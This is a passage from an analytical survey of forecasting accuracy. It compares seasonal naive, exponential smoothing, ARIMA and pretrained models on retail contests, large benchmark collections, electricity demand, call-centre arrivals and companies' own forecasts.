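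### Holidays that move

The data in the 2014 Walmart contest had a yearly cycle rather than a weekly one, and entrants had 143 weeks of history, fewer than three cycles. According to Kaggle's *Walmart Recruiting* task description, the weeks of the Super Bowl, Labor Day, Thanksgiving and Christmas counted five times as much as other weeks.

Seasonal naive forecasting copies the value from 52 weeks earlier, which can misplace holiday sales. Easter moves between weeks, and even a fixed date falls on a different weekday each year. If a retailer's weeks end on Friday, the week containing Christmas had one shopping day before the holiday in 2011 and three in 2012. Seasonal naive would therefore forecast the 2012 week from a week with two fewer shopping days before Christmas. Ordinary exponential smoothing has the same problem because it also assigns each seasonal term to a numbered week.

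All of the top eight entrants aligned holidays across years before forecasting. *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer, 2019) describes seasonal naive as a "surprisingly strong benchmark" even without that step. The third-placed entry, which finished 4% behind the winner, was close to a corrected seasonal naive forecast. For each week, it took a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year, with holidays aligned, and adjusted the result for growth and warm days.

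The entrant's code page, *Kaggle Walmart Recruiting Challenge Third Place*, also gives the score of a simpler version that used no judgement calls. This version only aligned the weeks, blended them and added store and department trends, and its error was 1.6% higher than the full entry's. These adjustments therefore removed about 23% of seasonal naive's error, compared with 27% for the winning entry.

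Aligning last year's weeks with this year's holidays puts holiday sales on the right dates, adding a trend allows for growth, and blending two weeks reduces the noise copied from last year. If the two weeks have the same expected sales and independent noise, averaging them equally lowers the RMSE by 13% compared with copying one of them. Blending can also help with alignment when a holiday falls partway between last year's weeks.

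The winner used exponential smoothing, but only after accounting for holidays and pooling seasonal patterns across stores. An STL decomposition then removed the seasonal component, and exponential smoothing forecast the rest. Bojer reports that the best single model of this kind would have won even without being averaged with the entrant's other models. This result shows that smoothing can work well on weekly data with yearly patterns, but not how much of the gain came from smoothing rather than from the better seasonal estimates.

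The Recruit contest had a similar difficulty because its test period included Golden Week, a cluster of Japanese public holidays that appeared only once in the 15 months of training data. Some entrants treated each holiday as a Saturday, the day before as a Friday and the day after as a Monday, which generally made their forecasts much more accurate. The same relabelling would work with seasonal naive forecasting. For a holiday on a Wednesday, a forecaster could copy last Saturday's visits instead of last Wednesday's.

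A Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate much as exponential smoothing does, finished 2.4% behind the winner of the Recruit competition. Like the leading entries, it could use data on holidays and advance reservations.

Among the kinds of outside information supplied to entrants, promotions, holidays and reservations, whose dates or numbers were known in advance, helped in most of the contests that included them. Weather and economic indicators added little, even though entrants had the actual values rather than forecasts. Weather hardly helped even in the contest about sales around storms. That contest was also easier than ordinary forecasting because entrants could see sales both before and after each storm.

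More recent models also benefit from extra variables. Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, with and without such variables on 42 of their benchmark tasks, some of which use data from M5, Rossmann and Favorita. Including them raised the model's skill score for probabilistic forecasts from 40.9% to 47.0%.

### Wikipedia page views

The Wikipedia competition was the only one of the six in which the naive forecast beat the seasonal naive forecast. Bojer and Meldgaard found that its 145,000 series had stronger trends and a closer relation between successive days than the product-level sales data. Interest in a page can rise or fall and stay at its new level, which makes the latest value a useful forecast.

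The age of the copied value explains only a small part of plain naive's advantage. For these forecasts, made 12 to 42 days ahead, plain naive copies a value that is 27 days old on average, and seasonal naive with a seven-day period copies one that is 30 days old. If the level wandered randomly and there were no weekly pattern or other noise, seasonal naive's typical error would be only about 5% larger. A strong weekly pattern would easily have offset that, so the pattern was probably weak on most pages.

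Entrants had no promotion or event dates, so the winner's 27% improvement over plain naive forecasting had to come from the page views themselves and basic facts such as each page's language. The winner used neural networks. A much simpler entry, which used Kalman filters for pages with a clear signal and medians of recent views for noisy ones, came eighth. Its error was about 6% higher than the winner's and about 23% lower than that of plain naive forecasting. Averaging recent values can therefore improve considerably on copying one of them, even without a strong seasonal pattern or information about coming events.

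## Large benchmark collections across many frequencies

Most of the competitions tested each series from a single starting date, and few of their series had more than one observation a day. Since 2024, researchers have assembled collections that range from one-minute server readings to yearly national statistics, mainly to compare pretrained forecasting models. Errors on such different data have no common unit, so the organisers measure each method's error relative to seasonal naive's on the same task.

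### GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) brings together 23 datasets with 144,000 series at ten frequencies, from every ten seconds to once a year. Each of its 97 tasks combines a dataset, a frequency and a horizon. Many datasets have a short horizon, one ten times as long and one fifteen times as long, which for hourly data can be 48, 480 and 720 hours. The last tenth of each dataset is test data, which the methods forecast in consecutive windows as long as the horizon.

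GIFT-Eval counts by task, so it weights series very differently than M4 does. M4 supplies 69% of the series in GIFT-Eval but only six of the 97 tasks, one for each M4 frequency. M4's 414 hourly series therefore count as much as its 48,000 monthly ones.

The main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of the whole forecast range instead of a single value. In practice, it averages the errors of several quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. Aksu and colleagues report AutoETS only in an appendix, but their main tables include AutoTheta, an automatic version of the Theta method, which is closely related to simple exponential smoothing.

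| CRPS divided by seasonal naive's | AutoARIMA | AutoTheta | Plain naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizons | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Medium horizons | 0.86 | 1.96 | 2.08 |
| Long horizons | 0.84 | 2.06 | 2.11 |
| Monthly data | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Quarterly data | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Economics and finance | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.36 |
| Sales | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Transport | 0.79 | 1.48 | 2.29 |
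| Energy | 0.86 | 2.29 | 1.72 |

AutoTheta beats seasonal naive at short horizons and on monthly and quarterly data, but at medium and long horizons its error is about twice that of seasonal naive. The quarterly series all come from M4, where the plain naive forecast also beat seasonal naive.

AutoTheta's point forecasts also fail at long horizons, where their percentage error is 3.15 times seasonal naive's, compared with 1.13 times at short horizons. Drift is a likely cause, because a small error in the slope can outweigh the daily pattern by step 720, much as Holt's trend did on M4's hourly series.

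AutoTheta's figures appear to be ordinary averages of ratios, so a few tasks with very bad results may also be inflating them. Ordinary averages of the results by domain and by horizon both give AutoTheta an overall ratio of 1.41. Geometric means give 1.26 and 1.32, which should have matched if the figures were themselves geometric means. AutoTheta's average rank also suggests that a few tasks inflate its ratios. Its rank is 17.4 at long horizons, hardly worse than seasonal naive's 16.9, and 13.5 against 16.7 at short horizons. The two methods are therefore probably closer on a typical long-horizon task than a ratio of 2.06 implies.

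### fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues use a geometric mean, which limits the influence of such tasks. Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, 24 have data at intervals of one minute to half an hour, 22 are hourly, 20 daily, 17 weekly and 17 monthly, quarterly or yearly. Typical horizons are one day for five-minute data (288 steps), a day or a week for hourly data, 28 days for daily data, 12 months for monthly data and eight quarters for quarterly data. Unlike GIFT-Eval, fev-bench does not reuse the same data with several horizons, because the results would be closely related.

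The number of starting dates depends on how many series a dataset contains. Datasets with fewer than ten series have up to 20 starting dates, those with 10 to 2,000 have up to ten, and larger ones have one. The 30,490 product series from M5 therefore still have a single test period.

Shchur and colleagues report win rates as well as skill scores. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the 20 other methods, across all tasks, in which it has the smaller error, counting a tie as half a win. The win rate is a rescaled average rank, so it does not show how often a method beats seasonal naive in particular.

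| | Point skill | Quantile skill | Point win rate | Quantile win rate | Point skill, 20-task subset | Quantile skill, 20-task subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 11.6% | 21.3% | 36.2% | 41.4% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoTheta | 11.0% | 5.5% | 33.3% | 27.9% | 14.8% | 8.5% |
| AutoETS | 2.3% | −26.8% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 2.3% | −9.4% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 19.6% | 0% | 0% |
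| Plain naive | −16.7% | −45.4% | 18.2% | 12.7% | −17.4% | −36.9% |

The subset contains 20 tasks chosen to represent the full benchmark with less computation. AutoETS's point forecasts are barely better than seasonal naive's on either set, whereas on M4's monthly series ETS had a 25% lower error than seasonal naive. The mix of frequencies probably explains much of the difference. Nearly half of the fev-bench tasks have hourly or more frequent data, and seasonal naive beat ETS by a wide margin on M4's hourly series.

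The balance of frequencies also affects other methods. When Shchur and colleagues gave each group of frequencies equal weight, the quantile skill of a combination of statistical models rose from 20.7% to 23.2%. The skill of Chronos-2, the best pretrained model in their study, fell from 47.3% to 44.1%. Statistical models therefore seem to do relatively better on lower-frequency data, which makes up a smaller share of the benchmark.

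AutoETS took a median of 3.5 seconds per 100 series, compared with 0.5 seconds for seasonal naive and 20.1 seconds for AutoARIMA. AutoETS exceeded the six-hour limit on three tasks, and AutoARIMA on four. The benchmark substitutes seasonal naive's score on those tasks, which pulls both methods' skill scores slightly towards zero.

### Why AutoETS wins often but scores badly on quantiles

On quantile forecasts, AutoETS has a much higher win rate than seasonal naive, but its average error is 27% larger. Both can be true because a win rate doesn't account for the size of each win or loss. Suppose AutoETS's error were 15% lower than seasonal naive's on 80 tasks and six times as large on the other 20. Its win rate would be 80%, but its skill score would be −26%.

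The averages do not show which tasks were responsible for AutoETS's skill of −26%, but one or two very poor results would not be enough, because the benchmark caps each error ratio at 100. If AutoETS matched seasonal naive on all other tasks, it would take five tasks at that cap, or ten tasks with ten times seasonal naive's error, to produce that score.

Long seasonal periods alone do not explain exponential smoothing's quantile results. Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical models only the latest 1,000 observations and a season length of at most 200, which excludes the daily cycle in five-minute data (288 steps). But AutoARIMA and AutoTheta ran under the same limits and still beat seasonal naive on quantile forecasts.

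AutoETS's quantile skill is −9.4% on the subset and, by subtraction, about −32% on the rest of the benchmark. Data more frequent than hourly make up almost the same share of each, 5 of the 20 tasks in the subset and 19 of the other 80. Something other than long periods must therefore account for the difference, though with only 20 tasks in the subset, chance could play a part.

Long periods may still explain why AutoETS's point forecasts did worse than AutoARIMA's. If the Python version used here drops the seasonal component when m is above 24, as the R version does, AutoETS modeled no daily pattern in any of the 24 tasks with data more frequent than hourly.

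The most likely cause of AutoETS's low score is that its forecast ranges are too wide. If a method's quantiles all equal its point forecast, its average quantile error equals its absolute error. With bell-shaped errors and a range of the right width, the quantile error is about 23% lower. So even if AutoETS's ranges had no width on any task and seasonal naive's ranges were perfect, AutoETS's skill would be about −26%. Its actual score is slightly worse, so narrow ranges are very unlikely to be the cause.

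Quantile error grows without limit as forecast ranges become too wide. With normally distributed errors, a range three times too wide raises the quantile error by 45%, and one ten times too wide makes it about four times as large. Some of AutoETS's ranges must therefore have been far too wide.

Multiplicative errors are one possible source. In an ETS model with additive errors, uncertainty about the level grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. With multiplicative errors, each shock changes the level by a percentage, so the uncertainty compounds. Suppose an hourly series is modeled without trend or seasonality, with α = 0.5 and one-step errors of about 50% of the level. A week ahead, the forecast's standard deviation is 3.3 times the current level with additive errors and about 180 times with multiplicative errors. Both models give the same point forecasts, so this problem would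 worsen the quantile score without affecting the point score.

### Forecast ranges based on past errors

A forecaster can also set the range from a method's past errors. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) did this with conformal prediction in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*. They set aside part of the history, measured each method's forecast errors on it, and found the margin that covered about 90% of those errors. They then applied that margin on either side of each new forecast.

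The comparison did not test AutoETS alone, but it included an average of AutoETS, a Theta model and another form of exponential smoothing. One of the datasets, NN5, contains 100 series of daily cash withdrawals, each 791 days long.

| NN5 daily data | 7 days ahead | 21 days ahead | 35 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive, error ÷ plain naive error | 0.455 | 0.605 | 0.525 |
| Smoothing average, error ÷ plain naive error | 0.365 | 0.508 | 0.430 |
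| Seasonal naive, width of range | 11.2 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Smoothing average, width of range | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Seasonal naive, actual values in range | 96.6% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Smoothing average, actual values in range | 98.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

Withdrawals have a strong weekly pattern, so seasonal naive has less than half the error of plain naive at seven days and at least 40% less error at the longer horizons. The smoothing average's error is 16% to 20% lower than seasonal naive's, and its forecast ranges are 9% to 15% narrower but still contain more of the actual values.

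Good smoothing forecasts can therefore have good ranges when the ranges are calculated from past errors. This fits the view that AutoETS's trouble on fev-bench comes from how it calculates uncertainty. A forecaster could keep AutoETS's point forecasts and replace its ranges with ones based on past errors.

Conformal prediction needs enough past errors to set the margin around a forecast. The M3 monthly series in the study have 66 observations, and only a fifth of the history was available for measuring the smoothing average's errors. That leaves about eleven errors at a nine-month horizon, so the largest one determines the margin. The ranges contained 84.5% of the actual values instead of the intended 90%.

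On the same M3 series, Achour and colleagues set seasonal naive's seasonal period equal to the forecast horizon, so at six months it forecasts July from January. Its error was 13% above plain naive's at three months, 16% above at six and 1% above at nine. The smoothing average used a seasonal period of 12 months, and its error was 23% to 29% below plain naive's. The seasonal naive results therefore don't show how well copying the same month of the previous year would work.

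The same setting does less harm on NN5, because 7, 21 and 35 days are all whole numbers of weeks. Each forecast still copies a value from the right weekday, but at the longer horizons that value is three or five weeks old even when a more recent one is available.

### How the choice of period decides a ranking

Limiting the season length can also put exponential smoothing at a disadvantage. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared pretrained models with seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost (a decision-tree method) on 30 datasets. To save computing time, Jerome and Simon capped the season length of ETS and ARIMA at 24 and fitted both to at most the latest 200 training observations. Seasonal naive, which they call "Naive", had no cap on its season length.

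For data recorded every 15 minutes, a daily cycle has 96 steps. A cap of 24 makes ETS fit a pattern that repeats every six hours, so it would treat noon and six in the morning as the same point in the cycle. Removing the cap would not fully solve the problem, because 200 such observations cover just over two days. As the simulations with two cycles showed, AutoETS may then leave out the seasonal pattern.

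With full training data, seasonal naive was the best of the four non-pretrained methods on seven datasets and ETS on six. Three of seasonal naive's seven wins came on data recorded every 10 or 15 minutes, where the cap prevents ETS from modeling a daily pattern. Its wins on monthly tourism data and on hourly electricity and traffic data are fairer comparisons, since the periods of 12 and 24 fit within the cap. Even these tests are narrow, because Jerome and Simon averaged each collection of many series, such as the tourism data, into one.

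The winner also depends on how the results are summarised. Seasonal naive had the lowest mean MASE, at 1.41, followed by ARIMA at 1.64, ETS at 1.71 and XGBoost at 2.43, but ARIMA won the most datasets, with eleven. Jerome and Simon recommend counting wins because a few datasets with very large errors dominate the means. However, a forecaster who has to choose one method for every dataset may care more about avoiding those large errors.

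Benchmarks can also weaken seasonal naive. *IND-Eval* sets a seasonal period m above 1 only when a series has a known cycle that is visible in the data and fits within the 4,096 observations given to the models. Under this rule and the periods it adopts from GIFT-Eval, 161 of its 187 tasks have m = 1, which reduces seasonal naive to the plain naive forecast. This is reasonable for many industrial processes, such as drilling runs and tablet batches, that have no fixed cycle.

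The rule gives odd results when the sampling rate changes. One dataset records power and voltage on a small electricity grid. At two-minute and five-minute intervals, seasonal naive copies the previous day. At ten-second intervals, a day has 8,640 observations, which exceeds the limit, so seasonal naive copies the last reading even though the grid has the same daily pattern.

*IND-Eval* took its m = 1 setting for daily electricity data from GIFT-Eval, so GIFT-Eval's baseline ignores the weekly pattern in those data too.

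The period can matter a lot for electricity use. Across the eight electricity tasks in *IND-Eval*, the plain naive error is 2.05 times the seasonal naive error. Two of those tasks have m = 1 and a ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio must average about 2.6 on the six with a daily cycle. A model with half the plain naive error on those six tasks would have a skill score of 50% with m = 1 and −30% with the daily period.

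### Where pretrained models stand

By late 2026, the best pretrained models beat both seasonal naive and automatic exponential smoothing by wide margins on these collections. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 has a point skill of 35.5%, and its average error is 34% lower than AutoETS's. Its quantile error is 58% lower, partly because AutoETS's quantile forecasts are so poor. Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series, less than AutoETS, though it ran on a graphics processor.

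Newer models have since ranked higher. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September technical report from Prior Labs, places TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 in the top five on the benchmark. The TabPFN-3.5 model ranks sixth, although it is a general model for tabular data with no special training on time series.

The size of the advantage varies with the data. In *IND-Eval*, TimesFM-3's point error is 29% lower than seasonal naive's on average, but only 8% lower on offshore drilling data, where m = 1. Older pretrained models can lose to simple methods. Jerome and Simon tested models available in early 2026 and found that the best of them beat all four other methods on 18 of 30 datasets. Seasonal naive beat every pretrained model on four datasets, including monthly tourism, and ETS did so on three, including monthly hospital data.

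Nearly all the benchmark data are public, so pretrained models may have been trained on the test series, an advantage that seasonal naive and exponential smoothing do not have. Aksu and colleagues found partial overlap between GIFT-Eval and the training data of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. They released a training collection of about 230 billion observations that does not overlap with GIFT-Eval, so that developers could train models for a fair test.

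Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any overlap, even with the earlier part of a series, and replace the model's results on the affected tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model without reported overlap. Developers reported overlap on 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5, and none for Chronos-2. The ranking stayed the same when Shchur and colleagues excluded Moirai-2.0 and every task with reported overlap for any other model.

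This check depends on developers knowing and disclosing what they trained on. Several of the people who built fev-bench also worked on Chronos-2, which makes outside tests more valuable. *IND-Eval* reports no documented overlap between its six industrial sources and the training data of the three pretrained models it tested, and those models rank in the same order on these sources as on the full benchmark. But some of the training collections are only partly public, so overlap is still possible. Registering forecasts before the outcomes exist would rule it out, but researchers would have to wait months for the results.

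## Electricity demand, call centres and business forecasts in use

Benchmarks usually give each series a single seasonal period, such as 24 for hourly data. Electricity demand has at least two cycles, because it varies with the time of day and between weekdays and weekends. Calls to a bank often follow the same two cycles. Forecasters must therefore choose which cycle seasonal naive repeats, and need a version of exponential smoothing that can follow both.

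### Repeating yesterday or last week

With hourly data, the seasonal naive method can repeat yesterday's values (m = 24) or those from the same day last week (m = 168). Yesterday's are more recent, but they come from the wrong kind of day when the forecast is for a Saturday or a Monday.

Suppose demand is lower by g on both weekend days, and the overall level takes a random step of variance τ² each day. Repeating yesterday's value then has a mean squared error of τ² on five days of the week and τ² + g² on the other two, an average of τ² + 2g²/7. Repeating last week's value copies the right kind of day, but the level has moved for seven days, so the mean squared error is 7τ². Repeating last week is better when g is more than about 4.6τ. If weekend demand is 15% lower, for example, repeating yesterday is better only if the level typically moves by more than 3.3% a day. Temporary noise adds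 the same amount to both errors.

Copying the most recent day of the same kind does better than either. Monday's forecast then comes from Friday, and Saturday's from the previous Sunday. The copied day is two days old on average, so the mean squared error falls to 2τ² if Saturdays and Sundays are alike.

Taylor, de Menezes and McSharry (2005), in *A comparison of univariate methods for forecasting electricity demand*, used the value from a week earlier as the forecast because they considered the longer cycle the sensible one to copy. A week contains a whole number of days, so the copied value has the right hour as well as the right weekday. A year does not contain a whole number of weeks, so for daily sales with weekly and yearly patterns, copying the same date last year gives the wrong weekday. Going back 364 days gives the right weekday at nearly the same time of year. *Low-hanging fruit*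 suggests following whichever cycle causes the larger swings, or averaging the two forecasts.

### Double seasonal smoothing

Ordinary Holt-Winters models only one seasonal cycle. With half-hourly data and m = 48, it keeps a single daily pattern. By Friday night that pattern reflects five weekdays, so the method forecasts Saturday as if it were another weekday, and the weekend then distorts Monday's forecast. With m = 336, every half-hour of the week has its own seasonal term, but the method updates each term only once a week. If demand at 8 p.m. rises on every day of the week, the method has to adjust seven separate terms.

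James Taylor's *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Double Seasonal Exponential Smoothing* (2003) adds a second set of seasonal terms. In the multiplicative version, d is an index for the time of day, with period m₁ = 48, and w is an index for the time of the week, with period m₂ = 336:

ℓ(t) = αy(t)/[d(t−m₁)w(t−m₂)] + (1−α)[ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1)],

d(t) = δy(t)/[ℓ(t)w(t−m₂)] + (1−δ)d(t−m₁),

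w(t) = ωy(t)/[ℓ(t)d(t−m₁)] + (1−ω)w(t−m₂).

The trend equation is the same as in Holt-Winters. For forecasts up to a day ahead,

ŷ(T+h) = [ℓ(T) + h·b(T)] × d(T+h−m₁) × w(T+h−m₂) + φ^h e(T).

The daily index describes the pattern common to all days, and the weekly index adjusts it for each day of the week. If the level is 30,000 megawatts, the daily index for 8 a.m. is 1.2 and the weekly index for Sunday at 8 a.m. is 0.7, then the forecast is 25,200 megawatts before the final term is included.

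That final term uses the latest error, e(T), which is actual demand minus what the level, trend and two indexes implied for that half-hour. Errors in electricity demand forecasts tend to persist, so if demand is above the forecast now, it will probably still be above it in half an hour. The parameter φ sets how quickly the correction fades. Taylor and colleagues estimated it at 0.98 per half-hour for England and Wales and 0.88 per hour for Rio de Janeiro.

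| Share of the latest error carried forward | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 96% | 78% | 62% | 38% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 88% | 46% | 22% | 5% |

With this correction in place, the level hardly needed to adapt. The estimates of α were only 0.02 and 0.01.

### Tests on electricity demand

The 2003 study forecast half-hourly demand in England and Wales from half an hour to a day ahead. De Ruiter (2017), in *Using Exponential Smoothing Methods for Modelling and Forecasting Short-Term Electricity Demand*, reused the data, which run for twelve weeks from 5 June 2000. The first eight weeks were for estimation and the last four for testing. Double seasonal smoothing was more accurate than Holt-Winters with one cycle and than an ARIMA model with both cycles. The comparison did not include seasonal naive, so it shows the value of modelling a second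 cycle but not how much smoothing improves on repeating last week's demand.

De Ruiter also tried a model by Hyndman and colleagues that keeps separate patterns for different kinds of day. With three kinds of day, it needs 144 starting values for the seasonal pattern, compared with 384 for double seasonal smoothing. Hyndman and colleagues had found their model more accurate on hourly utility and traffic data, but de Ruiter found double seasonal smoothing better on Taylor's series.

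Taylor and colleagues did include a seasonal naive forecast, which repeated the previous week's demand, in their later study. They used 30 weeks of hourly demand in Rio from 1996 and 30 weeks of half-hourly demand in England and Wales from 2000, and kept the last ten weeks of each for testing. Double seasonal smoothing beat the seasonal naive forecast on both series at every lead time up to 24 hours. In England and Wales, it had the lowest error of the six methods except between 6 and 16 hours ahead, where a regression method did better. The percentage errors appear only in charts, so the exact size of the gap is not available.

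Much of the weakness of repeating last week's demand comes from ignoring what has happened today, and a simple correction recovered much of the lost accuracy. Taylor and colleagues predicted the error in the copied value from the latest error and the error at the same hour the day before, then added the prediction to the forecast. For example, if demand this Tuesday morning is well above last Tuesday morning's, the corrected forecast for the afternoon will usually be higher too. The correction greatly improved the forecasts on both series, and in Rio it made them at least as good as a neural network's.

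Adjusting for the latest error cannot explain all of smoothing's advantage in Rio, because smoothing was still well ahead at 24 hours, when only 5% of that error remains in its forecast. Much of the rest probably comes from averaging several weeks to estimate the seasonal pattern, which avoids copying the noise in a single week.

Two series, each with one ten-week test period, are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, especially as Taylor had invented the winning method. The researchers also smoothed out public holidays before fitting any model, so the test leaves out a situation in which both methods do badly. In live use, seasonal naive would copy a bank holiday's low demand into the following week. Double seasonal smoothing would carry over part of the drop, some of it into the next day, because its daily index updates every day.

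Two weeks into the test period, Rio moved its clocks forward, which slightly changed the seasonal pattern. This made the test harder, especially since Taylor and colleagues did not re-estimate the parameters. They credit smoothing's success there partly to its robustness.

Neither seasonal naive forecasting nor exponential smoothing uses weather data. According to Taylor and colleagues, forecasters commonly switch to methods with outside variables when predicting more than about six hours ahead, and weather becomes critical beyond a day ahead.

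### Newer energy comparisons

In Jerome and Simon's 2026 benchmark, seasonal naive beat ETS on hourly electricity data, but ETS modelled only a daily cycle and had just over eight days of data. Taylor's method modelled daily and weekly cycles and had at least eight weeks of data. The two results are compatible, because one full week of data gives a smoothing model little basis for estimating how weekends differ from weekdays.

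Energy researchers now often use stronger baselines than seasonal naive forecasting or exponential smoothing. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained models with two decision-tree methods, XGBoost and random forest, on 54 energy datasets. Chronos-2, a pretrained model given extra variables such as weather forecasts where available, had a median scaled error of 0.472, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost. Forecasts were also more accurate for aggregated series, such as national demand. Taylor's series cover a whole state and a whole country, so a single household or building would probably be much harder to forecast with either seasonal naive forecasting or exponential smoothing.

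### Call centres

Call centre managers need forecasts for the next few hours to adjust staffing, and for the next few weeks to plan shifts. In 2008 Taylor compared methods on five series of half-hourly calls to a British retail bank, at lead times from half an hour to two weeks. Double seasonal smoothing and seasonal ARIMA did well up to two or three days ahead, but a simple historical average was hard to beat at longer lead times.

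One possible explanation is that the latest error soon fades. If errors in call forecasts persisted as strongly as those in electricity demand in England and Wales, 14% of today's error would remain after two days and 5% after three. A smoothing forecast would then depend almost entirely on its estimate of the weekly pattern, and a plain average can estimate that pattern about as well.

The average of the same half-hour over the last four weeks is a harder baseline to beat than seasonal naive, which copies last week. When the pattern is fixed and the noise is independent, the average has a 21% lower RMSE. A smoothing method that only matched the average would still beat seasonal naive comfortably, so Taylor's result is not evidence that copying last week is best at long lead times.

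*Forecasting intraday call arrivals using the seasonal moving average method* reports a similar effect of lead time for banks in the US, the UK and Israel. Other methods usually beat the seasonal average at the short and medium horizons used for scheduling staff, but not at the long horizons used for planning capacity. Combining the average with a neural network improved accuracy at all horizons.

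### Forecasts inside companies

Business planners often adjust a program's output to produce the final forecast. In *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* and later articles in the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, Morlidge calculated the error of companies' forecasts relative to that of the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last period's demand.

The largest sample covered about 17,500 products from eight consumer and industrial businesses, with an average of 29 periods each. Most of the data were monthly, and nearly all the forecasts were for one period ahead. All eight businesses used statistical forecasting software, but 52% of the forecasts had a larger error than the naive forecast. This share ranged from 42% in the best sample to 62% in the worst. Only 5% of the forecasts had less than half the naive error.

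The share was lower in Morlidge's first, smaller test, at 27% of 124 products from a consumer goods maker and 26% of 880 products from a durable goods maker. The "about half" figure therefore describes one group of companies and does not apply to all business forecasting.

A warehouse that replaces whatever it sold last period is in effect using the naive forecast. If the company's own forecasts have larger errors than this, it needs more safety stock than if it had not forecast at all.

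Products with many zeros make the 52% hard to interpret. Suppose a product sells one unit with probability p in each period and otherwise sells nothing. A forecast of p, the true average, has a mean absolute error of 2p(1−p), the same as the naive forecast's. The best forecast of average demand therefore has a relative error of about 1, and chance determines whether it falls above or below 1. At least a third of the values in Morlidge's large sample were zero, so some of the forecasts counted as failures may have been reasonable.

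Absolute errors also favour forecasts of zero for such products, which is why M5 used squared errors. Morlidge later proposed instead adding the size of the average error, which measures bias, to the average variation around it. For a product that sells 15 units over five periods, all in two of them, this leaves the score for forecasting the average at 3.6 but raises the score for forecasting zero from 3.0 to 6.6.

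The sample also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the people using it. Morlidge lists poor model choice, bad adjustments and unpredictable demand as possible causes, but can't say how much each contributed. An analysis of 334 industry series from M3, which had no company planners, gives some idea of accuracy without adjustments. Each of the 24 methods was less accurate than the naive forecast on more than 30% of the series one month ahead.

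Much of that could be chance, because M3 contains only one such forecast per series. If demand is normal noise around a fixed level, even a forecaster who knows the level will have a larger error than the naive forecast 35% of the time. Averaging over many periods makes chance matter much less in the company data, except for forecasts that are about as accurate as the naive one.

None of these figures compares company forecasts with seasonal naive. Seasonal naive would usually be the harder baseline to beat for products with a strong yearly pattern, so more of the forecasts might have failed to beat it.

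### Forecast value added

Companies can find out which steps in their forecasting process improve or reduce accuracy by measuring forecast value added, a method that Morlidge attributes to Gilliland. They record the forecast after each step and compare its error with that of the previous step, starting from a naive forecast. The following figures, for a seasonal product, are invented.

| Step | Error, % of demand | Value added, percentage points |
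|---|---|---|
| Plain naive | 30 | |
| Seasonal naive | 20 | +10 |
| Holt-Winters | 18 | +2 |
| After planners' changes | 21 | −3 |

The planners' changes made the final forecast 1 point worse than seasonal naive. A company that compared only the first and last rows would miss this and conclude that its process had cut the error by 9 points. It can trace the problem to the planners' changes only if it keeps the Holt-Winters forecast from before them.

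One bad month is not enough reason to remove a step. As SAS's *A naive forecast is not necessarily bad* (2014) points out, nobody knows in advance when the naive forecast will be more accurate, so a forecaster cannot use Morlidge's percentages to decide what to do about a particular product. Repeated measurement can show which products have forecasts that are consistently less accurate than the naive forecast.

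Morlidge recommends starting with products that combine high volume with a high relative error. In a set of 11,000 products, these made up 6% of the items but 64% of the avoidable error, defined as error above half the naive level. For steady, high-volume products, Morlidge advises improving the statistical method and letting planners intervene only when the case is overwhelming. Low-volume products are rarely worth much attention, and Morlidge suggests simple exponential smoothing for most of them.
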